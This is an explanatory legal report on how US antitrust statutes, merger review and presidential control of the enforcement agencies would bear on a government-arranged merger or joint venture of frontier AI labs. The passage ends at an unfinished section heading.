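# Antitrust law and a US government-arranged merger of AI labs

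## What a government-arranged merger would be, and which laws it meets

A government-arranged merger is a combination of rival companies that federal officials propose, broker or press for, whoever ends up owning the result. In artificial intelligence, it would combine some of the country's frontier AI labs, the companies or company divisions that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Supporters usually want the United States to stay ahead of China, or want to end a race in which each lab skimps on safety for fear of falling behind. Such a merger would be subject to antitrust law, the federal statutes that protect competition between firms. These statutes contain no general exception for mergers that a president wants. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce them.

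### The labs and their owners

The main US frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and SpaceXAI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's for-profit business, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. The business is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. After a restructuring in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the business, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*, and Microsoft held about 27%, according to Vaithyanathan (2026), *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*. Both figures are now out of date. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation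 of $730 billion before the new money, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. If all of it arrives, the new shares would make up about 13% of the company, and the foundation and Microsoft would each fall to about 23% unless they bought more. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing but had not settled on a date, according to Wehner (2026), *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

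Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, listed its shares in November 2026. Control of the company depends little on who invested in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Amazon has 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), and neither stake carries a vote on general matters.

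The other three labs are part of larger businesses. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta runs its own lab. Elon Musk's xAI merged with SpaceX early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). SpaceX has been a public company since June, Musk holds 84% of its votes, and it is in talks to merge with Tesla, according to *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* (Parekh, 2026).

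A division has to be separated from its parent company before it can be merged. The parties would have to decide which model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), code, training data, patents, chips and staff to transfer. Computing power would be especially hard to separate. Google trains its models on chips of its own design, in data centres that also serve its search and cloud businesses. A buyer who took the researchers and the weights but not the data centres would not have a working frontier lab.

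OpenAI and Anthropic also share investors, including Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia and Microsoft bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it. Several shareholders would therefore be on both sides of a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of them also sell the labs chips and computing capacity.

### Proposals for a combined project

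The oldest commitment of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any project that shared its values, took safety seriously, and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work) before OpenAI did. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

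Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have an AGI project of some form by 2027 or 2028. He thought it was more likely to resemble defence contracting than outright nationalisation, perhaps as a joint venture of cloud companies, labs and government that the labs would join more or less voluntarily. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a forced consolidation in one of its two endings. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing US companies and sell most of their computing power to the leading company.

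In 2026 the public argument was mostly about ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to own half of each large AI company. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this idea among several forms of "hard" and "soft" nationalisation and rejects them all, arguing that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches survive. The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold, and when readers took this as a call for a bailout, he followed it with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026).

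No federal official had publicly proposed merging the labs by early December 2026. The nearest thing was President Trump's remark on 5 June that the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies; he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). According to a report a month later, relayed in Deutscher's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026), OpenAI could hand over a 5% share. These plans would leave the labs as rivals, even if the government owned 5% of all three.

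### Three test deals

Since nobody has drafted a merger, the law needs hypothetical deals to work on.

Deal A is a full merger of two labs. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic would become one company with one board and one line of models. If one lab is a division of a larger company, the other buys that division from the parent.

Deal B is a joint venture in which two or more labs pool computing power and researchers to train a common model, under a contract or through a company they own together. The labs remain separate companies, each with its own shareholders, and keep selling their own products. This is the deal closest to Aschenbrenner's prediction.

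In Deal C, the federal government buys the labs' weights, code, chips and data centres and puts them into a project it owns. The sellers are paid and keep any parts of their business the government does not buy.

The forced sale in *AI 2027* most resembles Deal A, because a private company ends up with its rivals' assets, though it fits none of these deals exactly.

### The antitrust statutes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A violation requires at least two independent parties. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, including agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide up markets. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the court does not consider whether it caused harm or had a good reason. The Justice Department can also prosecute these agreements as crimes. In a 1940 case, the government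 accused the American optics maker Bausch & Lomb and Germany's Carl Zeiss of agreeing that neither would sell in certain territory without the other's consent. The companies settled. O'Keefe, in *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, calls this kind of geographic division a classic antitrust offence.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. This usually includes genuine joint ventures, where the partners put in real resources and make something that neither would have made alone. Despite the rule's name, only benefits to competition count. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' defence of its ban on competitive bidding, which was that price competition would produce shoddy and dangerous structures. The rule, in a passage that O'Keefe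 quotes, "focuses directly on the challenged restraint's impact on competitive conditions". Labs that told a judge they had stopped competing because competition made AI unsafe would be offering much the same defence.

National security arguments carry more weight with enforcers, who choose which cases to bring. O'Keefe collected twelve episodes in which such arguments affected the outcome of an antitrust matter. The study found that presidents played an important part in reconciling security and economic aims, and that economic concerns came to matter more over time when the two conflicted. O'Keefe warns that the findings are quite uncertain because there are so few cases.

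Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits gaining or keeping monopoly power by shutting out rivals rather than by having a better product. A single firm can violate it, though being a monopolist is lawful in itself. The section also covers attempts and conspiracies to monopolise.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act (1914), the main merger statute, forbids acquisitions of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition. Because the statute says "may", the government can sue before any harm has occurred, and courts have developed tests for predicting whether a merger will cause it. Section 7 covers assets as well as stock, so it would still apply if a lab were separated from Alphabet or Meta for the merger.

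Section 7 also covers purchases of part of a company. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that du Pont's 23% stake in General Motors violated it. Merger law elsewhere often applies only if the buyer gains control. As a result, Vaithyanathan shows, authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between AI labs and large technology companies since late 2023 and found nearly all of them outside merger law. The British authority, for example, concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it, so there was no merger to review. Section 7 does not require control, but it exempts purchases made solely for investment.

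Section 7 applies directly to Deal A. Section 1 applies to Deal B for as long as the venture lasts, and section 7 can also apply when the parents form it, since the Supreme Court held in 1964 that section 7 covers joint ventures. Deal C is different because of who the buyer is. The antitrust laws bind "persons", and the Court held in 2004, in a case about the Postal Service, that an arm of the federal government is not one. A federal agency that bought the labs' assets for itself would therefore probably commit no antitrust offence. The same reasoning would not protect a private company merely because the government held some of its shares, nor would it protect the sellers if they agreed among themselves on the price to demand.

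### Why legal form matters

*Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984) explains the difference between Deals A and B. Copperweld, a steel company, had bought the pipe maker Regal Tube. When a former Regal manager set up a rival business, Copperweld and Regal tried to hinder it, and a jury found that the parent and subsidiary had conspired with each other. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict. It reasoned that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary have a complete unity of interest, so an arrangement between them does not bring together independent decision-makers and section 1 does not apply.

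If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, a court might well treat that as illegal per se, whatever the safety case, because it would be an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell. If the two had lawfully merged beforehand, the same delay would be one company's decision about its own products. Only section 2 of the Sherman Act could then apply, and only if the company had monopoly power, or threatened to get it, and used the delay to exclude rivals. The Court admitted that, under its reading, a single firm may restrain trade unreasonably without breaking the Act.

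In *Copperweld*, the Court said that the original acquisition remains open to challenge under section 1 and section 7. The legal risk in Deal A is therefore concentrated in the acquisition, whereas in Deal B it recurs with every joint decision. Setting up a company to hold the venture does not remove that recurring risk. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the 32 football teams had licensed their logos through a jointly owned company and argued that this made them a single firm. The Court disagreed because each team was still a separate business with its own interests. Parents in Deal B could train a model together under the rule of reason and still commit a per se offence by using the venture's meetings to agree on what each would charge for its own products.

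Section 1 may apply to the promise in OpenAI's charter, depending on how the lab carries it out. A lab that stops competing on its own initiative has made no agreement with anyone. Once it negotiates terms with the project it means to assist, which the charter provided for, there are two parties and section 1 applies.

### Permission and compulsion

An antitrust exemption takes some conduct outside the antitrust laws, but it does not force anyone to sell. If Congress declared any merger of frontier labs lawful, each lab's owners could still refuse to merge. The exemption bills of 2026 concern cooperation among AI companies and would not force a sale either.

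A merger involving a Delaware corporation such as Anthropic needs approval from its board and then from holders of a majority of its voting stock. The trust chose four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders have enough votes to decide the shareholder vote on their own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing as saying that public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Lichtenberg adds that if most of the co-founders cannot agree, their votes are instead split in the same proportions as the public's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would make the founders' consent the most important.

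At OpenAI, the decision depends on the foundation. Musk can decide for SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes at Alphabet, although selling a division might not require a shareholder vote, because Delaware law requires one only when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets. So a president who wanted the labs to combine by consent would have to persuade perhaps a few dozen people. Researchers who dislike the new project could still resign, even with an antitrust exemption.

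Forcing a merger would require a different kind of law. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that a president could not do so without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, which makes the forced sale in *AI 2027* legally doubtful. Congress could pass a new statute, but the Fifth Amendment would then require just compensation, normally market value, rather than the $20 and bus fare that Ackerman suggested for the AI companies' owners. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at the closing price of $88.91 that Zinner gives for 20 November. That figure assumes about 17 billion shares, because Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the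 company.

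## How merger review would treat a combination of frontier labs

If the owners of two labs agreed to merge, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 would require them to notify the antitrust agencies and wait before closing the deal. This requirement, known as premerger notification, gives the agencies time to decide whether to sue under section 7 while the companies are still separate.

### Notification and the waiting period

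In 2026, the duty to file generally applies when a buyer would hold more than $133.9 million of the target's voting stock or assets, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Axinn. For deals of up to $535.5 million, the size of the companies also matters. Any frontier lab would sell for far more than that, so Deal A would need a filing whichever labs took part. The filing fee is $2.46 million for deals of $5.869 billion or more.

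The filing form is in dispute. An expanded version took effect in February 2025, but a federal court in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026, finding that its benefits to enforcement did not reasonably outweigh the burden on companies. Filers have since gone back to the earlier form, which is nearly 50 years old. It requires them to describe the deal, list their US revenues by industry code, and attach the documents that officers or directors used to judge the deal's effect on competition. The FTC appealed, but the appeals court paused the case until 31 December 2026, as Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026) reports. The FTC told the court that it aimed to publish any proposed new rule by the end of the year, according to DLA Piper (2026). The form used would matter little to a merger of frontier labs, because the agencies would hear of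 the deal anyway and can demand any information the form leaves out.

Once both companies have filed, they wait 30 days while one of the two agencies takes a first look. If neither agency acts, they may close the deal. If the agency has concerns, it issues a "second request" for documents and data, which stops the clock until both companies have complied. A typical response runs to millions of pages and can take several months. Another 30-day wait follows, and companies often agree to extend it. Under the Justice Department's model agreement of July 2026, the usual wait after compliance is 60 days, down from 90, according to Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request*. Second requests are rare. The agencies issued 41 for the 1,944 deals reported in fiscal 2025, about 2%, according to figures on Mondaq. A merger of two leading labs would ordinarily be an obvious candidate for one.

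To block a merger, the Justice Department has to ask a federal district court for an injunction, and in practice the FTC does too. The FTC used to run a parallel case before its own administrative judge, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced in early 2026 that it would challenge mergers only in federal court, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The agency usually first seeks a preliminary injunction, which keeps the companies apart until trial. Many companies abandon the deal if they lose at that stage. At trial, the government has to show a reasonable probability that the merger would substantially lessen competition, which is more than a possibility but less than certainty.

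An administration that wanted the merger could skip most of these steps by ending the waiting period early or letting it run out. But the agencies never formally approve a merger, so the merged lab would gain no immunity. Chambers notes that no statute of limitations applies to the agencies' challenges, so a later administration could sue to break the company up. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue.

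For Deal B, the duty to notify depends on how the labs set up the joint venture. If they only sign a contract to train a model together, nobody acquires stock or assets and there may be nothing to report. If they form a corporation, the rules treat each lab as a buyer of its stock. If they form a partnership or a limited liability company, they have to file only if one of them will control it, which means having a right to at least half of its profits, or of its assets if it dissolves. Two labs with equal shares would both have control, but three labs with a third each would not, so the three could start a venture worth hundreds of billions of dollars without filing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act would still apply to all these arrangements.

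### When the government is the buyer

The notification statute, which OpenJurist reproduces as *Premerger notification and waiting period*, exempts "transfers to or from a Federal agency" and transactions that another federal statute specifically exempts from the antitrust laws. If Congress passed such a statute for a merger of labs, the labs would not have to file. A president's public support would not exempt them, because it is not a statute.

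Deal C falls under the exemption for federal agencies if an agency is itself the buyer. If the Department of Energy bought the labs' weights, code and data centres, neither the department nor the labs would have to notify. The same exemption would cover a federal agency that took a 5% stake in OpenAI.

The notification rules would treat a company that the government merely controlled differently from an agency. FTC staff (2000) agreed in an informal letter that the rules apply to a corporation that an agency controls, but not to an agency itself, even one organised as a corporation. In another letter, FTC staff said that the sale of a company controlled by a state university was reportable. A legislative charter may not change the answer, since FTC staff (2022) treated a pension corporation created by a foreign statute as an ordinary entity. These letters do not bind the Commission, but they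 suggest that if Congress wanted to spare a national AI project from filing, it should make the project a federal agency or write the exemption into the law.

Because the exemption also covers transfers *from* an agency, the government could buy the assets of several labs and later sell them all to one private company, and neither step would require notification. The result would be much like Deal A. Section 7 might not even cover the sale to the company, because it forbids acquiring the assets "of another person" (Justia, *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another*, 2024), and the Supreme Court's ruling on the Postal Service suggests that a federal agency is not a person. A separate statute requires federal agencies to get the Attorney General's advice on antitrust before selling valuable property to a private buyer, but the advice is not binding. The buyer would still be subject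 to section 2 of the Sherman Act.

### Which market the labs compete in

To win a section 7 case, the government normally has to define a market and show that competition in it would suffer. A product market contains products that customers regard as close substitutes. Economists test a proposed market by imagining that one company sold everything in it. If that company could profitably raise prices by about 5%, or make the product worse by a similar amount, the market is wide enough. If too many customers would switch to something else, economists add that alternative to the market and repeat the test.

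The labs sell to different kinds of customers, and the relevant market may differ for each. A software company that pays for access to a model can test a rival's model on its own work and switch if the price rises. It might accept a much weaker model for sorting emails but not for writing complex software. The government could therefore propose a market for frontier models sold to businesses, or a narrower one for coding agents, and would look for support in the labs' price lists, customer surveys and internal documents. For free chatbots, it would have to measure changes in quality, privacy or usage limits instead of price.

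A court could also treat competition to develop the next model as a market. In *Illumina v. FTC* (2023), a federal appeals court accepted a market for the research, development and commercialisation of blood tests that detect many cancers at once, although only one company had begun to sell such a test. According to a September 2026 article from the National Association of Attorneys General, the court reasoned that if a market could contain only finished products, antitrust law could never protect competition in research. In January 2026, another court went further than *Illumina* and stopped Edwards Lifesciences from buying the start-up JenaValve in a market for a heart device where no product had yet received clearance from the US regulator. Sales figures are a poor measure of who is ahead in developing a new product, so a court looking at AI labs would have to compare computing power,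 research staff and the results of recent models.

Merging labs also compete for staff, and a researcher who wants to train the largest models has only a few possible employers. The 2023 Merger Guidelines, which set out how the antitrust agencies analyse deals, cover labour markets. Section 7 protects competition in any line of commerce, so the government needs to prove harm in only one market, whether for products, research or jobs.

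Two recent decisions favour the labs. In November 2025, a judge ruled against the FTC in its case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors and found that Meta had no monopoly. The FTC has appealed. In February 2026, the Justice Department allowed the two largest stock-photo companies, Getty Images and Shutterstock, to merge without conditions. According to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), one reason was that AI image generators had become real competition for stock photographs. Labs could similarly argue that ordinary software, specialised models and older, cheaper models limit what they can charge.

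### The presumption of illegality

The 2023 guidelines are still in effect. WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reports that both agencies confirmed them in February 2025, and Chambers describes them as still shaping merger review in July 2026. Under the guidelines, the agencies measure concentration with the HHI (Herfindahl-Hirschman Index), the sum of the squared market shares of every firm in a market. A market with one seller has an HHI of 10,000. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points to the HHI and either leaves the index above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30% of the market.

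Suppose five labs have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of a market. The HHI is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100, or 2,250. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares, so a merger of the two largest labs adds 2 × 30 × 25, or 1,500 points.

| Labs that merge | Combined share | Increase in HHI | HHI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2,250 |
| The two smallest | 25% | 300 | 2,550 |
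| The two largest | 55% | 1,500 | 3,750 |
| The three largest | 75% | 3,700 | 5,950 |

No two of these labs could merge without triggering the presumption. Even the two smallest would exceed the 100-point limit three times over.

A wider market changes the result for a merger of two labs. Suppose the same five labs make only half of all sales, and ten smaller suppliers have 5% each. If the two largest labs merged, they would have 27.5% of the market and the HHI would be about 1,188, so there would be no presumption. A merger of the three largest would still trigger it, because they would have 37.5%. A case about a two-lab merger could therefore depend almost entirely on how the judge defines the market.

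The guidelines do not bind judges, but the presumption also exists in case law. The Supreme Court created it in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), where it held that a merger giving one bank at least 30% of the local market was presumptively unlawful. The merging companies can rebut the presumption with evidence that the market shares give a false picture of future competition. Under *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990), an appeals court decision that later courts have followed, the stronger the government's initial case, the more evidence the companies need. If they succeed, the government has to prove its case with further evidence.

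### Efficiencies and failing firms

Merging labs would probably claim that together they could do more with the same chips and researchers. They could pool their computing power for one larger training run instead of paying for two similar ones. According to Chambers, the agencies require that such savings be verifiable, be impossible to achieve without the merger, outweigh the harm to customers, and not come from an anticompetitive reduction in output or service.

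The labs would struggle most to show that they need a merger. They could rent more computing power, or train one model jointly under Deal B and still compete for customers. Every advantage the government claimed for a joint venture would make a full merger harder to justify. Courts have also been unreceptive to such arguments. In 2001, a federal appeals court ordered a preliminary injunction against the merger of Heinz and Beech-Nut, the second- and third-largest American baby food makers, which had argued that merging would let them take on the market leader, Gerber. Two trailing labs that wanted to combine against the leader would face that precedent.

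The safety argument is harder to fit into this framework. If a merged lab could test its models for longer because no rival was about to overtake it, it would release them later than two competing labs would have. Merger law treats a loss of output or innovation as harm, so the benefit that supporters care about most would count as evidence against the deal. The labs could present safety as a product feature, since business customers pay for models that leak less data and make fewer dangerous mistakes. This might count if the labs could measure the improvement and show that it required a merger. A lower risk of catastrophe is a different kind of benefit, because it goes mainly to people other than the customers who would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

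A company that is about to collapse has another defence. If it cannot pay its debts, cannot reorganise in bankruptcy and has searched in good faith for a buyer that would do less harm to competition, a rival may acquire it. The reasoning is that its assets would otherwise leave the market, so the merger itself does little to reduce competition. OpenAI and Anthropic are far from meeting these conditions, since investors have recently put enormous sums into both. A lab inside Alphabet or Meta would also struggle to show that it was about to fail while its parent could afford to fund it.

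A weak but solvent lab could rely on *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), in which the Supreme Court allowed a merger of coal producers despite their high market shares because the acquired company had used up or committed most of its coal reserves and could not compete for many new contracts. A lab that sold plenty of access to its current model but had no chips or money to train the next one would be in a similar position. It would have to prove this with its own records, and the argument would fail if they showed that another investor or a cloud company was willing to supply the computing power.

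### New labs, open weights and foreign rivals

A merger would do little lasting harm if new competitors could quickly replace the one that disappeared, so the agencies ask whether entry would be timely, likely and large enough to undo the damage. Hundreds of companies build products on top of AI models, but few could replace a frontier lab. A replacement would need chips, data centres, researchers and enough money to operate until it released its first competitive model. Evidence that a large technology company was already building a frontier lab would help the merging firms much more than a list of start-ups.

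Open-weight models are a stronger argument for allowing the merger. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable hardware can run the model or sell access to it, and competition among sellers keeps the price near the cost of computing. A merged lab could not buy up or withdraw the published copies. If a fifth of its customers would move to an open-weight model after a small price rise, the judge would probably include such models in the market, and the merged lab's share would fall. However, open-weight models might not protect customers who need the newest capabilities. The argument would also be weak if one of the merging labs had been publishing the weights, since the merged company could stop releasing new ones.

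Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models. Whether those models belong in the relevant market depends on whether American customers actually use them, not on their developers' nationality. Government contractors and companies that handle sensitive data may be unwilling or unable to use a Chinese model, and for them a merger of American labs could remove the only close alternative. Officials promoting the merger would help the labs show that they faced competition if they argued that China had nearly caught up. But if those officials also told American businesses not to trust Chinese models, a plaintiff could cite their statements as evidence that customers had no alternative to the merged lab.

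### National security and other public benefits

*Philadelphia National Bank* is also the main obstacle to a national security argument for the merger. The merging banks, the second- and third-largest in the Philadelphia area, argued that a bigger bank could compete with New York banks for large loans and bring business to the city. The Supreme Court ruled that a gain in one market could not excuse a loss of competition in another. It added that a merger that harms competition is unlawful even if, "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits," it does more good than harm. In the Court's view, Congress had already chosen to protect competition, knowing that this might have drawbacks. Congress later gave banks a special defence, but AI labs have no such defence.

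The parallel with AI is close. A White House that wanted an American champion to compete with China would be asking American customers to accept less choice in exchange for gains abroad or to the country as a whole. Under the 1963 ruling, a judge could accept this argument in full and still have to find that the merger violated section 7.

A court has more freedom when it decides whether to issue a preliminary injunction. When the FTC requests one, the judge must weigh the equities, meaning the public and private interests on each side, as well as the agency's chance of winning. In *FTC v. Alliant Techsystems* (1992), Alliant wanted to buy Olin's ordnance division, and the two were the only American makers of the main ammunition for the Army's Abrams tank. The companies argued against an injunction on the ground that the deal would serve national defence, but the court granted it because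 the merger would have left the Army with no competing bids.

Alliant's only real customer for this ammunition was the military, so its interests were fairly easy to assess. A merger of frontier labs would also affect millions of businesses and private users. A judge would probably listen carefully to a formal statement from the Department of War that the country needed the merger, and might even refuse a preliminary injunction because of it, but at the section 7 trial the judge would have to apply *Philadelphia National Bank*. If the agencies had declined to sue, the labs would be arguing that the country needed the merger against a state or a private plaintiff.

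In 2006, the FTC let Boeing and Lockheed Martin combine their rocket-launch businesses as United Launch Alliance, partly for national security reasons. The military's role in merger review is also growing. Under a 2023 defence law, some merging companies must send the Department of War a copy of their premerger filing. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), which the Justice Department joined, raises the possibility of requiring merging companies to give details of their federal contracts even where their businesses do not overlap.

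### Licences, hires and minority stakes

AI companies have found ways to combine without an ordinary merger. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI start-up Inflection, along with many of its key employees, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Less than a year earlier, Inflection had raised about $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. It remained a separate company but lost most of the people who had made it a competitor. Amazon made a similar arrangement with the start-up Adept, and Nvidia announced one worth $20 billion with the chip company Groq.

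In what lawyers call a reverse acquihire, the buyer hires a start-up's founders and main engineers and takes a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the start-up free to license the same technology to others. Premerger notification covers acquisitions of voting stock, assets and interests in unincorporated businesses. Employment contracts and non-exclusive licences are usually none of these, so the buyer does not have to file or wait. According to Goodwin, US agencies had brought no enforcement action against such a deal by mid-2026, although Ferguson said in January that the FTC was examining whether some of them should have been reported. Authorities elsewhere have read their merger rules broadly to cover these deals. Vaithyanathan notes that the British authority reviewed Microsoft's deal with Inflection on its merits before clearing it, and that Brazil ordered a review because the arrangement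 worked much like a conventional acquisition.

The FTC is considering new rules for deals that leave a start-up "intact but not competitively viable". It is also concerned about convertible securities, which a buyer can later exchange for voting stock. The buyer may not have to notify the antitrust agencies until it makes the exchange, when the start-up may already have stopped competing. NetChoice (2026), a trade group for technology companies, replied that the agencies would exceed their authority if they used informal clarifications to widen the duty to notify, and that any change should go through full rulemaking with economic analysis.

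Section 7 applies to the purchase of "any part of the assets" of another company, whatever the price and whether or not anyone had to file a merger notification. In 1960, a federal court held that Columbia Pictures had acquired assets from Universal when it took an exclusive licence to distribute Universal's old films on television. It is harder to treat a non-exclusive licence as an acquisition, because the seller keeps the right to use and sell what it has licensed. It is harder still to treat hiring as one, because a company does not own its employees. A plaintiff would have to persuade the court to treat the licence, the hires and any promises by the investors as one transaction.

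The National Association of Attorneys General article argues that the case law is flexible enough for this. If *General Dynamics* allows a company to show that its market share overstates its future strength, a plaintiff should be able to show that market share understates the future strength of a start-up with few sales but an excellent research team. The article accepts that many of these deals are harmless or useful, for instance when a start-up cannot afford to bring its technology to market alone. To prove harm, a plaintiff would have to show what the start-up would probably have become without the deal, which is difficult even for ordinary acquisitions of young companies.

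Minority stakes are easier to bring under section 7, as the case over du Pont's stake in General Motors showed. The notification rules are narrower. They cover voting stock and exempt stakes of up to 10% held only as an investment. The FTC is considering making explicit that investors lose this exemption if they use their shares to influence a company's prices, quality or output. Some stakes are far larger, such as the 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, that Meta bought for about $14.3 billion in 2025. Meta also hired Scale's founder to run its own AI work. Even without control, a company with a stake in a competitor has less reason to take the competitor's customers and may gain access to its confidential plans.

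Two labs that wanted to avoid the waiting period could copy these deals. With the White House's encouragement, one could license the other's model weights, hire most of its researchers and buy non-voting shares, and might not have to notify anyone. But the labs are direct competitors, so section 1 of the Sherman Act would apply to their agreement even if a court decided that no assets had changed hands. If it decided that they had, the plaintiff could use both labs' market shares to invoke the same presumption of illegality as in an open merger.

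## Who could challenge a merger that the White House wants

The president can keep the Justice Department and the FTC from suing to stop a merger, but has no such power over state attorneys general, the labs' customers or foreign competition authorities.

### What the executive can do alone

An administration can help a merger most easily by not challenging it, which courts will not order the antitrust agencies to do, or by ending the premerger waiting period early. Neither choice gives the merged lab immunity, so a later administration could still bring a case.

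The government can sue decades after an acquisition. Du Pont built up its stake in General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and the government sued only in 1949. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the government may sue whenever an acquisition threatens an effect that section 7 forbids, and it judged the threat by conditions at the time of the suit. By then du Pont supplied most of General Motors' paint and lacquer. On this reasoning, a merger of labs that seemed harmless in 2027 could face a federal suit in 2037 if the merged lab had come to dominate its market.

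Delay does make a remedy harder. Du Pont only had to give up shares, whereas merged labs would have mixed their staff and trained new models together. A judge could give each of two successor companies a copy of the latest model, since weights are easy to copy, but could not make researchers work for either company. The market may also have changed by then. The FTC lost its case over Instagram and WhatsApp, which Meta had bought in 2012 and 2014 without a challenge, and Goodwin treats the case as an example of how difficult late challenges are.

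Labs that want a stated position from the government can ask the Antitrust Division for a business review letter. They describe the planned arrangement in full, and the Division says whether it currently intends to sue. The Division can change its mind, and the letter does not bind the FTC, a court or a private plaintiff. In practice, the letter mainly removes the fear of criminal charges. It would be more useful for Deal B, the joint venture, than for a full merger, which has its own review process. Arnold & Porter reports that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. Labs planning a venture would therefore have little official guidance to use instead of a letter.

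A settlement gives merging companies firmer protection than a decision not to sue. The Justice Department files a complaint, the companies accept conditions, and a judge enters the terms as a court judgment, known as a consent decree. A later administration could enforce the decree but generally could not bring the same claim again unless the facts had changed. A White House that wanted to protect a merged lab from later federal lawsuits might therefore do better to sue it and settle than to leave it alone, though a judge would have to review the settlement.

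| Federal action | Could a later administration sue? | Could states and customers sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to sue | Yes | Yes |
| Ending the waiting period early | Yes | Yes |
| Business review letter | Yes | Yes |
| Justice Department consent decree | To enforce the decree, or over new facts | Yes |

### The president's control of the FTC

Until recently, the FTC might have sued against a president's wishes. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

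Slaughter sued and won in the lower court, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC enforces some 80 statutes, writes binding rules and sues companies on behalf of the United States. The majority considered this executive power and concluded that the people who exercise it must answer to the president, who may dismiss them at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal at will.

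In April 2026 the Commission had only two members, both Republicans. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, defends having two antitrust agencies, although the ruling left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department. Commissioners could still vote to challenge a merger the president wanted, but the president could replace them before the case reached trial.

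### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

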